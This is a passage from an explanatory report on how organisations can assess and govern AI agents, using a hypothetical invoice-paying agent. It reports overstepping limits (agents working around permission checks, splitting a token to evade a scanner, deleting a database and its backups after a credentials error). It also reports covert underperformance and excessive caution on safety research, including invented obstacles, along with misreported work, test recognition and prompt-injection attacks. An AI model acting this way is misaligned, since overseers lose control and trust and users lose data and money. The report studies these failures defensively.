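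A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative because researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

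The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic checker in a product it sells. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue, and it fits other evidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

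People seem to pay more attention when asked about something they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety. Still, a clerk would probably do better with one list of the day's payments, with the unusual ones marked, than with 200 separate pop-ups. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which sending more requests to a tired reviewer can make the outcome worse.

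*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically than less experienced users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. This style of supervision may work well for programming, where a user can often undo a bad change, but it would work poorly for the invoice agent, because interrupting it after a payment does not bring the money back.

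Letting people write their own rules may not help either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the user's request. People who decided on each action individually blocked about 60% of the excessive ones. People who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 40%.

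Most of this resulted from participants' choices rather than the software. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Software can enforce only decisions that someone has made, so these rules sent the decision back to the participants later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. The study was a simulation, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, so the exact gap is uncertain.

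### What enforcement still needs

Supporters of agentic profiles have a good reply to the fourth view. A program can check only for what someone has set it up to find. The company could check payment amounts perfectly and still have no rule about helpers, because nobody had thought of helpers as a risk. Joshi and colleagues say their software can enforce only the parts of a standard that concern an agent's actions, and they take those requirements from existing standards. Gekker and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches in a framework for agents that extends the AI RMF and turns its principles into enforceable limits.

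A rule that bans a category of tools also depends on sorting the tools correctly. In a separate test, Yan used an AI model to sort tools by what they could do, so that a "never" rule would cover the right ones. This method missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

The other common objection is that strict checks get in the way of useful work. Anthropic's automatic checker shows the trade-off. Its fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a small set of risky ones. Adding a slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of missed risky actions to 17%.

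If those rates applied to 1,000 legitimate invoices, the strict version would hold up 85 and the lenient version 4. The rates come from programming, so they are only a rough guide to accounts work. But a clerk faced with 85 false alarms might soon start approving held payments without reading them, which would recreate the problem that automatic checks were supposed to solve.

The company also has to decide what happens when the checking software fails. Reddy and colleagues' programs let the action go ahead, which keeps work moving, while AgenticRei blocks it. Blocking is better for payments, since a late payment is usually easier to put right than a stolen one. The company could reasonably let an agent look up a supplier's address without the check.

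## Does the risk come from the tools an agent holds?

Most established ways of assessing AI start with the model. Banks check that a model works before they rely on it, and AI developers publish system cards, which report how a new model performed in safety tests. The alternative is to start with the tools and ask what damage an agent could do with them. Under this approach, an agent that can pay bills needs close scrutiny whichever model it runs on.

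A model-based assessment saves effort because one developer can run tests for thousands of customers, few of whom could run them themselves. It also covers things a list of tools cannot, such as how easily hidden text misleads the agent. But a tool-based assessment is easier for the customer to act on. The imaginary company can find out in an afternoon which tools its invoice agent has, and can remove one, whereas it cannot inspect the agent's model and may not hear when the vendor changes it.

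The choice affects when a company reassesses its agent. If most of the risk comes from the model, the company should reassess when the vendor releases a new version. If most of it comes from the tools, it should reassess whenever someone adds a tool or raises a limit, which can happen on any working day.

### How an agent's powers grow

Tool-use creep can happen in four ways. First, and most simply, people add tools without a new review, as the company did when it gave its agent a browser and later the power to create helpers. Second, old permissions tend to stay in place. *MCP-38* (2026) is a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It describes how MCP servers, the programs that offer the tools, request wider permissions as they gain features but keep those permissions after developers remove the features.

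A tool can also change after approval. A company might approve a supplier-lookup tool that only reads records, and the tool's maker might later add a function that edits them, while the name in the company's inventory stays the same. Even a change to a tool's description can be dangerous, because the agent reads the description to learn how to use the tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious servers that hide instructions in tool descriptions to make an agent leak data. A company should therefore record each tool's version and description at approval, and review the tool again if either changes.

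An agent sometimes picks a more powerful tool than the task needs. Suppose the invoice agent has one tool that corrects a single ledger entry and another that rewrites the whole ledger. If it uses the second to fix a typing error, it uses more authority than the task needs, although its permissions have not changed.

Finally, an agent may find or create capabilities that nobody gave it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, or worked around safety filters or faulty permission controls. Each time, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of the model outputs that Anthropic monitored in its own use. At that upper limit, an agent producing 10,000 outputs a month would do something like this about once a month.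 The rate may differ for an agent that pays invoices, because Anthropic's staff give the model very different work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly reports that, in simulated coding work, Astra sometimes gave automated processes broader permissions than the task required, though OpenAI says this was very uncommon.

An up-to-date inventory can reveal which tools have been added or altered. The company also needs a log of the agent's actions to discover when the agent has chosen a more powerful tool than it needed or made itself a new one.

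### What a tool inventory records

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's draft agentic profile, a company lists every tool its agent can call and records four things about each one. The first is consequence scope, which is whether the tool reads, writes or executes (executing includes running a command or sending money). The second is reversibility, which is whether someone can undo the result. The other two are the credentials the tool uses and the risks it creates in combination with other tools.

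The invoice agent's inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Scope | Can the company undo it? | Credentials | Combination to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Read | It cannot undo a leak | Access to the department's mailbox | With the browser, which could carry private mail out |
| Look up suppliers | Read | Nothing to undo | Read-only database login | With payments, if a supplier's record is out of date |
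| Pay bills | Execute | Rarely, once the recipient has moved the money | Bank access, with a payment limit | With anything that brings in outsiders' text |
| Browse the web | Read, or write if it can submit forms | Not once it has submitted a form | None, or logins to suppliers' sites | With payments, if a fraudulent page supplies bank details |
| Create helpers | Execute | It can stop a helper but not undo its payments | Whatever the helper inherits | With payments, if helpers can pay too |

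A tool's scope, meaning whether it can read or write, is a poor guide to harm on its own. A tool that can read every email in the company is more dangerous than one that can write to the office lunch calendar. The browser's entry also depends on details that a hurried reviewer might skip, such as whether the browser can fill in forms. If it can, it could change the company's account on a supplier's site.

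The inventory works best for narrow tools. A tool that runs computer commands takes up one line in the inventory, but it may let an agent read files, delete them and contact other computers. Listing its consequences would mean listing most of what a computer can do. A company would do better to replace such a tool with several narrower ones where possible, and otherwise to treat the tool as able to do anything its credentials allow.

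Software can do some of the listing. *AgentBound* (2025) compared automatically generated lists of capabilities with human-written lists for 48 MCP servers. Each list covered 17 possible capabilities, and the two versions agreed on 787 of the 816 entries, or 96%. But only 28 of the 48 lists matched completely, so a company would still need someone to check the results.

### Why combinations are hard to review

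An agent that can read private mail, read text from outsiders and send messages can leak a company's mail, even though each of these tasks is ordinary office work. In an example from Anthropic's system card, an attacker sends an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack succeeds, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes with almost no extra effort.

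Every step in that attack uses an approved permission. Chu describes this kind of harm as arising from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any single one. *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent also gains the combined powers of all its tools.

Checking every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 20 tools give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 220 hours. Adding one more tool would create 20 new pairs and 190 new triples, or another 35 hours of work.

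A practical shortcut is to ask whether each tool gives access to private data, whether it brings in text that outsiders can write, and whether it can send information out or make a lasting change. For 20 tools, that takes 60 answers. An agent needs a closer look if its tools together produce a yes to all three questions.

The invoice agent reaches that point with only its mail tool and browser. The mailbox contains private data and text from strangers. The browser can send information out, because even a request for a web page can carry data in the address. Restricting the browser to a fixed list of suppliers' sites would mostly close that route.

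These questions would not catch every bad combination. For example, an agent with access to the supplier database and the payment tool can send money to a closed account if nobody has updated the supplier's record. This error involves no text from an outsider and no leak.

Combinations can also develop slowly. If an agent has long-term memory, a document it reads today may corrupt that memory and affect a payment weeks later. Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that persist across sessions, so there is little evidence on how well agents resist them.

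### Estimating what an action could cost

In action-consequence mapping, the company adds to the inventory what could go wrong with each action, how likely that is, how likely someone is to catch it in time, and what it would cost.

Suppose a larger company's agent pays suppliers in batches of $200,000. In 2% of batches it picks the wrong supplier, and staff fail to catch half of those errors. If the company cannot get the money back, its expected loss per batch is:

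0.02 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $2,000

If the bank can recall the payment at a cost of $5,000, the expected loss is much smaller:

0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50

The agent makes the same number of mistakes in both cases. To get the loss down to $50 without a recall, the company would need a model that picked the wrong supplier in only 0.05% of batches. Asking the bank to hold large payments for a day might be easier.

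An expected loss can be misleading when losses are rare and large. Without a recall, about 99 batches in 100 cost the firm nothing and the other costs it $200,000. A small firm might not survive that loss, so it should record the largest possible loss as well as the average.

The probabilities are the weak part of the method. The 2% could come from tests with simulated payments or from past records, but a few months of records contain very few errors. Five errors in 250 batches would give a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 4.6%, so the expected loss could be from about $900 to $4,600.

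The share of errors that staff miss is even harder to estimate, because nobody noticed those errors at the time. The company could plant known mistakes and count how many its clerks find, but clerks who know about the exercise will probably check more carefully than usual. Neither figure would apply to fraud, since fraudsters look for the cases that the agent and the clerks get wrong.

The method is still useful for comparing two designs. A recall makes the expected loss 40 times smaller whether the error rate is 2% or 4%, so the company can decide that a recall is worth arranging without knowing the true rate.

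### AURA's risk score

A more general method is to give each action a single score. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score an action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and transparency, in each context where the dimension applies. They then take a weighted average and put it on a scale from 0 to 100:

γ = 100 × [Σ *u*(*d*) × Σ *p*(*c*|*d*) × *s*(*c*,*d*)] ÷ Σ *u*(*d*)

Here *s* is the score for a context *c* and dimension *d*, *p* is the weight of that context within the dimension, and *u* is the weight of the dimension. The outer sums run over dimensions and the inner one over contexts. A language model proposes the dimensions and scores, and people can correct them. In the sample thresholds, software approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

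An average can hide one very serious risk. Suppose a large payment scores 0.9 for irrecoverable loss and 0.1 on each of four other dimensions, all with equal weight. The average is 0.26, so the payment gets a score of 26 and is approved automatically.

Satta Chiris and Mishra partly anticipate this problem. They also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. The payment scores 64, and they recommend a targeted review for actions with a low average and uneven risk. However, their sample thresholds use only the average, so a company that adopted them should add a rule that sends an action to a person whenever any single score is very high.

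Their suggested weights could make the problem worse. Half of the total goes to universal dimensions drawn from 11 governance frameworks, including the AI RMF. Another 40% goes to dimensions specific to the field, and 10% to risks unique to the action. A danger that appeared only in the last group could add at most 10 points, however serious it was.

AURA can cover harms that are hard to price, such as a loss of privacy, which is an advantage over a calculation in dollars. But a score of 26 is neither a probability nor an amount of money, so the company cannot check it against what later happens. The scores also come largely from a language model, and Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that such models can give different answers when the same question is reworded. For payments, the simpler calculation is probably more useful, because a manager can see and challenge each number in it.

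### Experiments on tool choice

Researchers have begun to measure how often agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three modest tools and three powerful ones, and any of the six could do the whole job. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager, and it could either submit the ordinary personnel form or write directly to the company's database and skip the usual checks. The researchers made the modest tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a failed connection, to see what the agent did next.

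Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all the modest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did this in fewer than 10% of tasks, while the small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Six of the 11 models exceeded 30%. Over-privileged choices became more common after tools failed. In 5 tasks GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away, in 13 it did so after one modest tool had failed, and in 35 it did so after two had failed.

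Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. For one small model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The tasks were harmless, so learning only to refuse harmful requests would not teach a model to avoid these choices.

One remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried this in October 2026 with the same tasks and eight models. They added a label to each tool's description stating its type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels in the same format that gave response times instead did not reduce over-privileged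 choices in any model.

Most of that improvement came from the agent only delaying its use of powerful tools. It tried each modest tool once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one. The share of tasks it finished without any powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When Parkinson and colleagues combined the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege and retry failed tools first, the share rose to 51.1%.

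The benchmark's main measure does not count these delayed choices. After each modest tool has failed once, the agent can use a powerful one without a penalty, even though a second call to any modest tool would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on the main measure but used a powerful tool in 87.3% of tasks. An agent can also score low while completing few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5% in the October test but completed only 19.9% of tasks, because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Stopping may well be the right response for a payment agent.

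Small differences in how researchers run and score these tests can change the results greatly. Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of tasks in the original experiment and 12.9% in the October one. In *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose over-privileged sets of tools in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.0% because *FORTIS* counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even an extra one with no more power than the rest. A company choosing a model could reach opposite conclusions depending on which benchmark it used.

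The strongest models now available are newer than those tested, so current rates of over-privileged choices may be lower. But in the 544 tasks, removing the powerful tools would have reduced these choices to zero for every model, because the less powerful tools were always enough. In real work, an agent will sometimes need a powerful tool, and the company could grant it for that task alone.

### Experiments on prompt injection

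Some of the most detailed evidence on prompt injection comes from a public competition in which people tried to mislead AI agents with text in emails, web pages, files and other data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

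The type of work made less difference than the model. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents with specialised tools, 3.13% against agents operating a computer screen and 2.51% against coding agents. Agents with specialised tools were therefore about twice as vulnerable as coding agents, whereas the most vulnerable model was 17 times as vulnerable as the least. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks.

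Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to this kind of single-turn attack. The attackers could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Someone who sends the invoice agent a fraudulent bill would know much less, but could keep sending bills for months.

Figures for a single model suggest that its working environment can matter far more. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempted attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%.

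Repeated attempts raise the attackers' success rate less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, attackers would have reached 79% after only eight attempts. The figures are consistent with attacks succeeding easily in some situations and almost always failing in others. A company would therefore learn more from finding the situations where its agent is vulnerable than from an average success rate.

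Newer models resist these attacks much better. OpenAI reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts had an 8.5% chance of success against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. The GPT and Claude figures come from different sets of attacks, so they do not show which company's model is safer.

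Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true rate at which attacks succeed could still be as high as about 2%. An agent that accepts mail from anyone and can send money still needs a payment limit.

### What deployed tools can do

There is less evidence on the permissions companies give their agents, and the available surveys cover the software that supplies the tools. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP servers and found that 1,438, or 56%, used network functions. Nearly half, 1,237, used functions that give access to the computer's own resources.

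A server's category is an unreliable guide to what it can do. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) catalogued 21,097 MCP servers and screened 4,806 of them. Of those screened, 787 (16.4%) appeared able to handle files even though their category did not mention files. Many probably have a good reason, since a memory tool, for example, has to save data somewhere. The mismatch is a rough sign of where to look for trouble, and the percentage does not measure how many servers are dangerous.

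According to the same research, approving each request may give less protection than it seems to. When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the approval prompt is based on what the agent has asked the tool to do, but the program behind the tool runs with the computer's general file permissions. A clerk might approve a request to open one invoice without realising that the program could also open the payroll.

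These surveys show what tools can do, but not which ones companies connect to their agents or how much access they allow. A company can measure this by comparing the permissions it has granted with those its agent used in the past three months. It could then check whether the agent needs any of the unused permissions for rare jobs, such as closing the year's accounts, and withdraw the rest.

### A deleted database

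Some agents have already destroyed important data. Satta Chiris and Mishra list the deletion of a database at Replit, which makes a coding agent, as an example of catastrophic loss. The PocketOS deletion is more useful here because the company's chief executive described the agent's permissions. The agent ran into a credentials error and then used its blanket deletion rights to delete the database and the backups.

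The sequence resembles the experiments on tool choice, in which errors often led agents to use more powerful tools. OpenAI has tested for the same tendency by placing obstacles, such as access-denied errors, in simulated office work. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the obstacle in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these tests had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the additional safeguards that might have blocked the agents.

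Narrower permissions would have protected the PocketOS database whichever model was running. A more cautious model might also have saved it by stopping at the credentials error, but on OpenAI's figures, even a much better model would sometimes have carried on. To that extent, the case supports assessing risk by the tools an agent holds. It does not establish how often such failures happen, because companies rarely announce that their agent met an error and stopped.

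### How much depends on the model

The best evidence for a model-based assessment comes from tests that give different models the same tasks. OpenAI placed several models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software, and deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. For unauthorised transactions, the risk closest to the invoice agent's work, the rates were 38.0% and 6.8%.

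Instructions mattered too. When OpenAI gave Sol a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, its overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, with the same model and tools. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An assessment of the model alone or an inventory of its tools would miss most of Sol's improvement.

All these figures measure how often an agent goes wrong. The expected loss also depends on the cost of each failure, which depends mainly on the agent's tools. If the average cost of a failure stayed the same, replacing Sol with Astra would cut the expected loss by about 82%. The company could also lower a payment limit from $50,000 to $5,000, which would cut the largest possible loss on one payment by 90%.

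The payment limit is the more reliable of the two estimates, though. The company knows it exactly, and software can enforce it on every payment. The agent's failure rate is known only from tests on other people's tasks, and it may change with the next update. This is a good reason to start with the tools and then use model tests to choose between vendors. It also strengthens the case for listing tools and permissions in the inventory under Govern 1.6.

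The risk does not come from tools alone. Models with the same tools differed more than fivefold in OpenAI's tests. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when working with code but often failed when working through a graphical screen. The tasks and the attacker's opportunities also differed between those two settings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tools.

An experiment that varied both the model and the tools could settle the question. Researchers could test five models with each of four sets of tools, giving 20 combinations, on the same accounts job and the same few thousand invoices. The tests would include ordinary errors and determined attackers, and researchers would measure the money lost as well as the number of failures. If losses varied more between sets of tools than between models, companies should put most of their effort into the tools. The experiment would also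 show whether a strong model with a browser is safer than a weak model without one.

The experiment would be useful to companies only if it compared models and limits that they might realistically choose. Comparing a $5 payment limit with a $5 million limit would make the tools look decisive, and comparing the best model of 2026 with one from 2023 would do the same for the model.

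## Does an agent's behaviour in testing predict its behaviour in use?

A company that chooses a model by its failure rate in tests assumes that the agent will do about as well on real work. If that is true, a few weeks of testing can justify letting an agent pay bills. If not, the company has little idea how often the agent will pay the wrong person.

People often call the difference behavioural drift, but the term covers several causes that need different remedies.

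| Cause | How it could affect the invoice agent | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Model update by the supplier | The new version questions fewer invoices | Repeat the original tests on the new version |
| Accumulated memory | A note saved in March makes the agent trust the wrong bank account in June | Run the same task with the memory cleared |
| Long tasks | By the 300th invoice in a session, the agent no longer applies a rule it received at the start | Compare early and late actions in one session |
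| Changed environment | Suppliers adopt a new invoice format that the agent misreads | Compare recent invoices with the test invoices |
| Attack | Hidden text changes where the agent sends money | Trace what the agent read before the payment |
| Influence from other agents | One helper skips a check and others copy it | Run the agent alone, then with the others |
| Recognition of tests | The agent checks bank details carefully only when the invoices look artificial | Test with copies of real work |

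An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test has behaved worse in use since its first day, so the difference is not really drift. A company that takes its baseline from the agent's first month at work will never see the gap, because that baseline already includes the worse behaviour. If it takes the baseline from tests, the gap will show up at once but look like a sudden change. The company needs both baselines to tell test recognition from drift.

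### How well tests forecast real use

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour with what its models did after release. The study used about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers cut off old conversations before a reply, had a newer model write that reply, and used an AI grader to look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then looked for the same misbehaviour in real traffic after the newer model's release. They fixed the forecast for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but reconstructed the earlier forecasts afterwards.

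When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, these replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, cover only prohibited content. For that content, they predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92% for the replays.

Forecasts of the actual rates were less accurate, generally wrong by a factor of up to two to five. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real one, rather than from changes in what users asked. If the set-ups had matched, the largest error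 would have been about 2.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

The same study contains real data on drift. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI was adjusting its instructions to the models during this period, so the models themselves may not have been the cause. But the variation would affect a customer either way, because a rate measured in the week of approval could be wrong a month later even without a new version.

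These results are for single replies in a chat. An agent's work is harder to replay because its actions depend on outside systems that have since changed. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI employees, using another AI model to simulate the tools. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly picked the replay 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulation could draw on the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network access. An accounts department could more simply run last month's invoices through the agent with a simulated payment tool.

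*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), published by the digital bank Nubank, compares simulated and real customer conversations for four deployed versions of an agent that handles card deliveries. For each version, 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones were scored, and the two sets of scores were highly correlated. With only four versions, though, even a correlation of 0.9 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

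Better evidence comes from a live test at Nubank, which used its simulations to choose a new model for a later agent, then tried the model on real customers alongside the old one. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points. Simulation therefore helped Nubank choose between versions, but the study does not follow one unchanged version over time, so it provides little evidence about drift.

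Tests can also miss a whole type of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model designed to work alone for long periods, it got around restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not captured. In one case, a scanner blocked an action because it contained an access token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as the program ran. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a barrier, which may be why nobody had written a test for this.

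Tests sometimes catch problems before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release after internal tests. The model had sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and had misreported what it had done. A list of failures in use leaves out faults caught this way, so it will make testing look less effective than it is.

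### Agents that recognise a test

Models can easily recognise most conventional tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the records in every group of conventional tests, and mislabelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

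A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily behave differently in one. A model that raises the possibility unprompted is more worrying. In tests of whether the model would deceive or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. In those tests, the researchers' monitor also more often judged that this awareness had affected the model's decisions. Replays of real conversations largely avoided the problem, as their rates of awareness were at most 2.6 times those in real use.

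Newer models show more signs of recognising tests. The news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less useful. The newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs. A low rate of misbehaviour in a recognisable test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it was a year ago, although a high rate is still a good reason to reject a model.

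The simplest precaution is to test the invoice agent on real invoices from last year, with a few bank details altered. These would be harder to recognise as a test than invented invoices, which can contain obvious clues such as a supplier called "Test Ltd" or a bill for exactly $1,000. They would also be closer to the agent's actual work.

### What a model update can change

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) recommend using software to detect updates that a supplier does not announce. The software regularly queries the supplier's system for the version in use and changes the agent's approval status when the reported version changes.

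An update can improve a model in most ways and still introduce a new fault. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-6 Astra caused far fewer unintended harms than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, found that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the user, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

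OpenAI tested for this by giving Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version, while Sol showed essentially no gap. The newsletter thezvi quotes these results in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

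*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the runs in which Astra openly refused, and 4.7 points after it also removed those in which Astra stated in its reasoning that it intended to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which Astra expressed any ethical doubt in its reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

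Those figures come from staged tasks, but OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday use of Astra. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra explicitly decided in its reasoning to withhold help without telling the user. The true rates may be higher, because in the staged tasks most of the gap remained even when the reasoning contained no such statement. The company's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment in the sessions where researchers first noticed it.

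Accounts work raises fewer ethical doubts than teaching a model to evade monitors, so there is no reason to expect the same rates from an invoice agent. But the same kind of fault could occur if, for example, the agent left a difficult invoice unpaid and reported that it had finished the batch. Checking whether each payment was correct would miss this, so the company should also compare the number of invoices it received with the number the agent paid, refused or referred to a clerk.

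### Long tasks and inherited habits

Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. Their agents traded stocks in a simulation while under pressure from messages and market news to pursue a different goal. Several models drifted, mainly because they continued patterns from earlier in their own record.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with eight newer or comparable models. The agent had to maximise profit, while the pressure was to cut emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step as:

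drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) ÷ total budget

If the agent has invested all its money, its score is the share in the wrong stocks. An agent with $80,000 in the right stocks and $20,000 in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

Over 30 steps, every model except the old GPT-4o-mini showed no drift or almost none. The researchers also had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Some other models recognised the right goal but did not fully return to it. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across these tests.

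Better instructions helped in some cases. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to be used for the goal. A smaller set of simulations of a hospital emergency room suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting. The stock-trading results came from only ten runs per experiment, so they are better evidence that inherited drift can happen than of how often it does.

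If the imaginary company updates its model in the middle of a month-end session, the new model will read a record full of the old model's habits. Starting a new session with the original instructions would be safer, even if the agent has to look up some information again.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The better models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failure and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's working record was, so length alone does not reliably predict them. An average over many runs would hide the breakdowns, so testers should also look at the worst runs.

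The survey also warns about compaction, in which an agent's scaffolding shortens a long record to save space. Compaction can silently delete earlier material. If it deleted the rule against taking bank details from web pages, the invoice agent might break the rule because the model no longer received it. The scaffolding could prevent this by adding the company's rules back in full after each compaction.

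*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that goal drift is hard to catch as it happens because each step can look reasonable, and that a check at the end may find the problem only after the agent has done a lot of work. By then, an agent that pays bills may already have sent the money. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and says that training for this skill kept the model within its instructions for longer. That finding came from a deployed internal model, but OpenAI gives no rates.

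### How cheating spreads between agents

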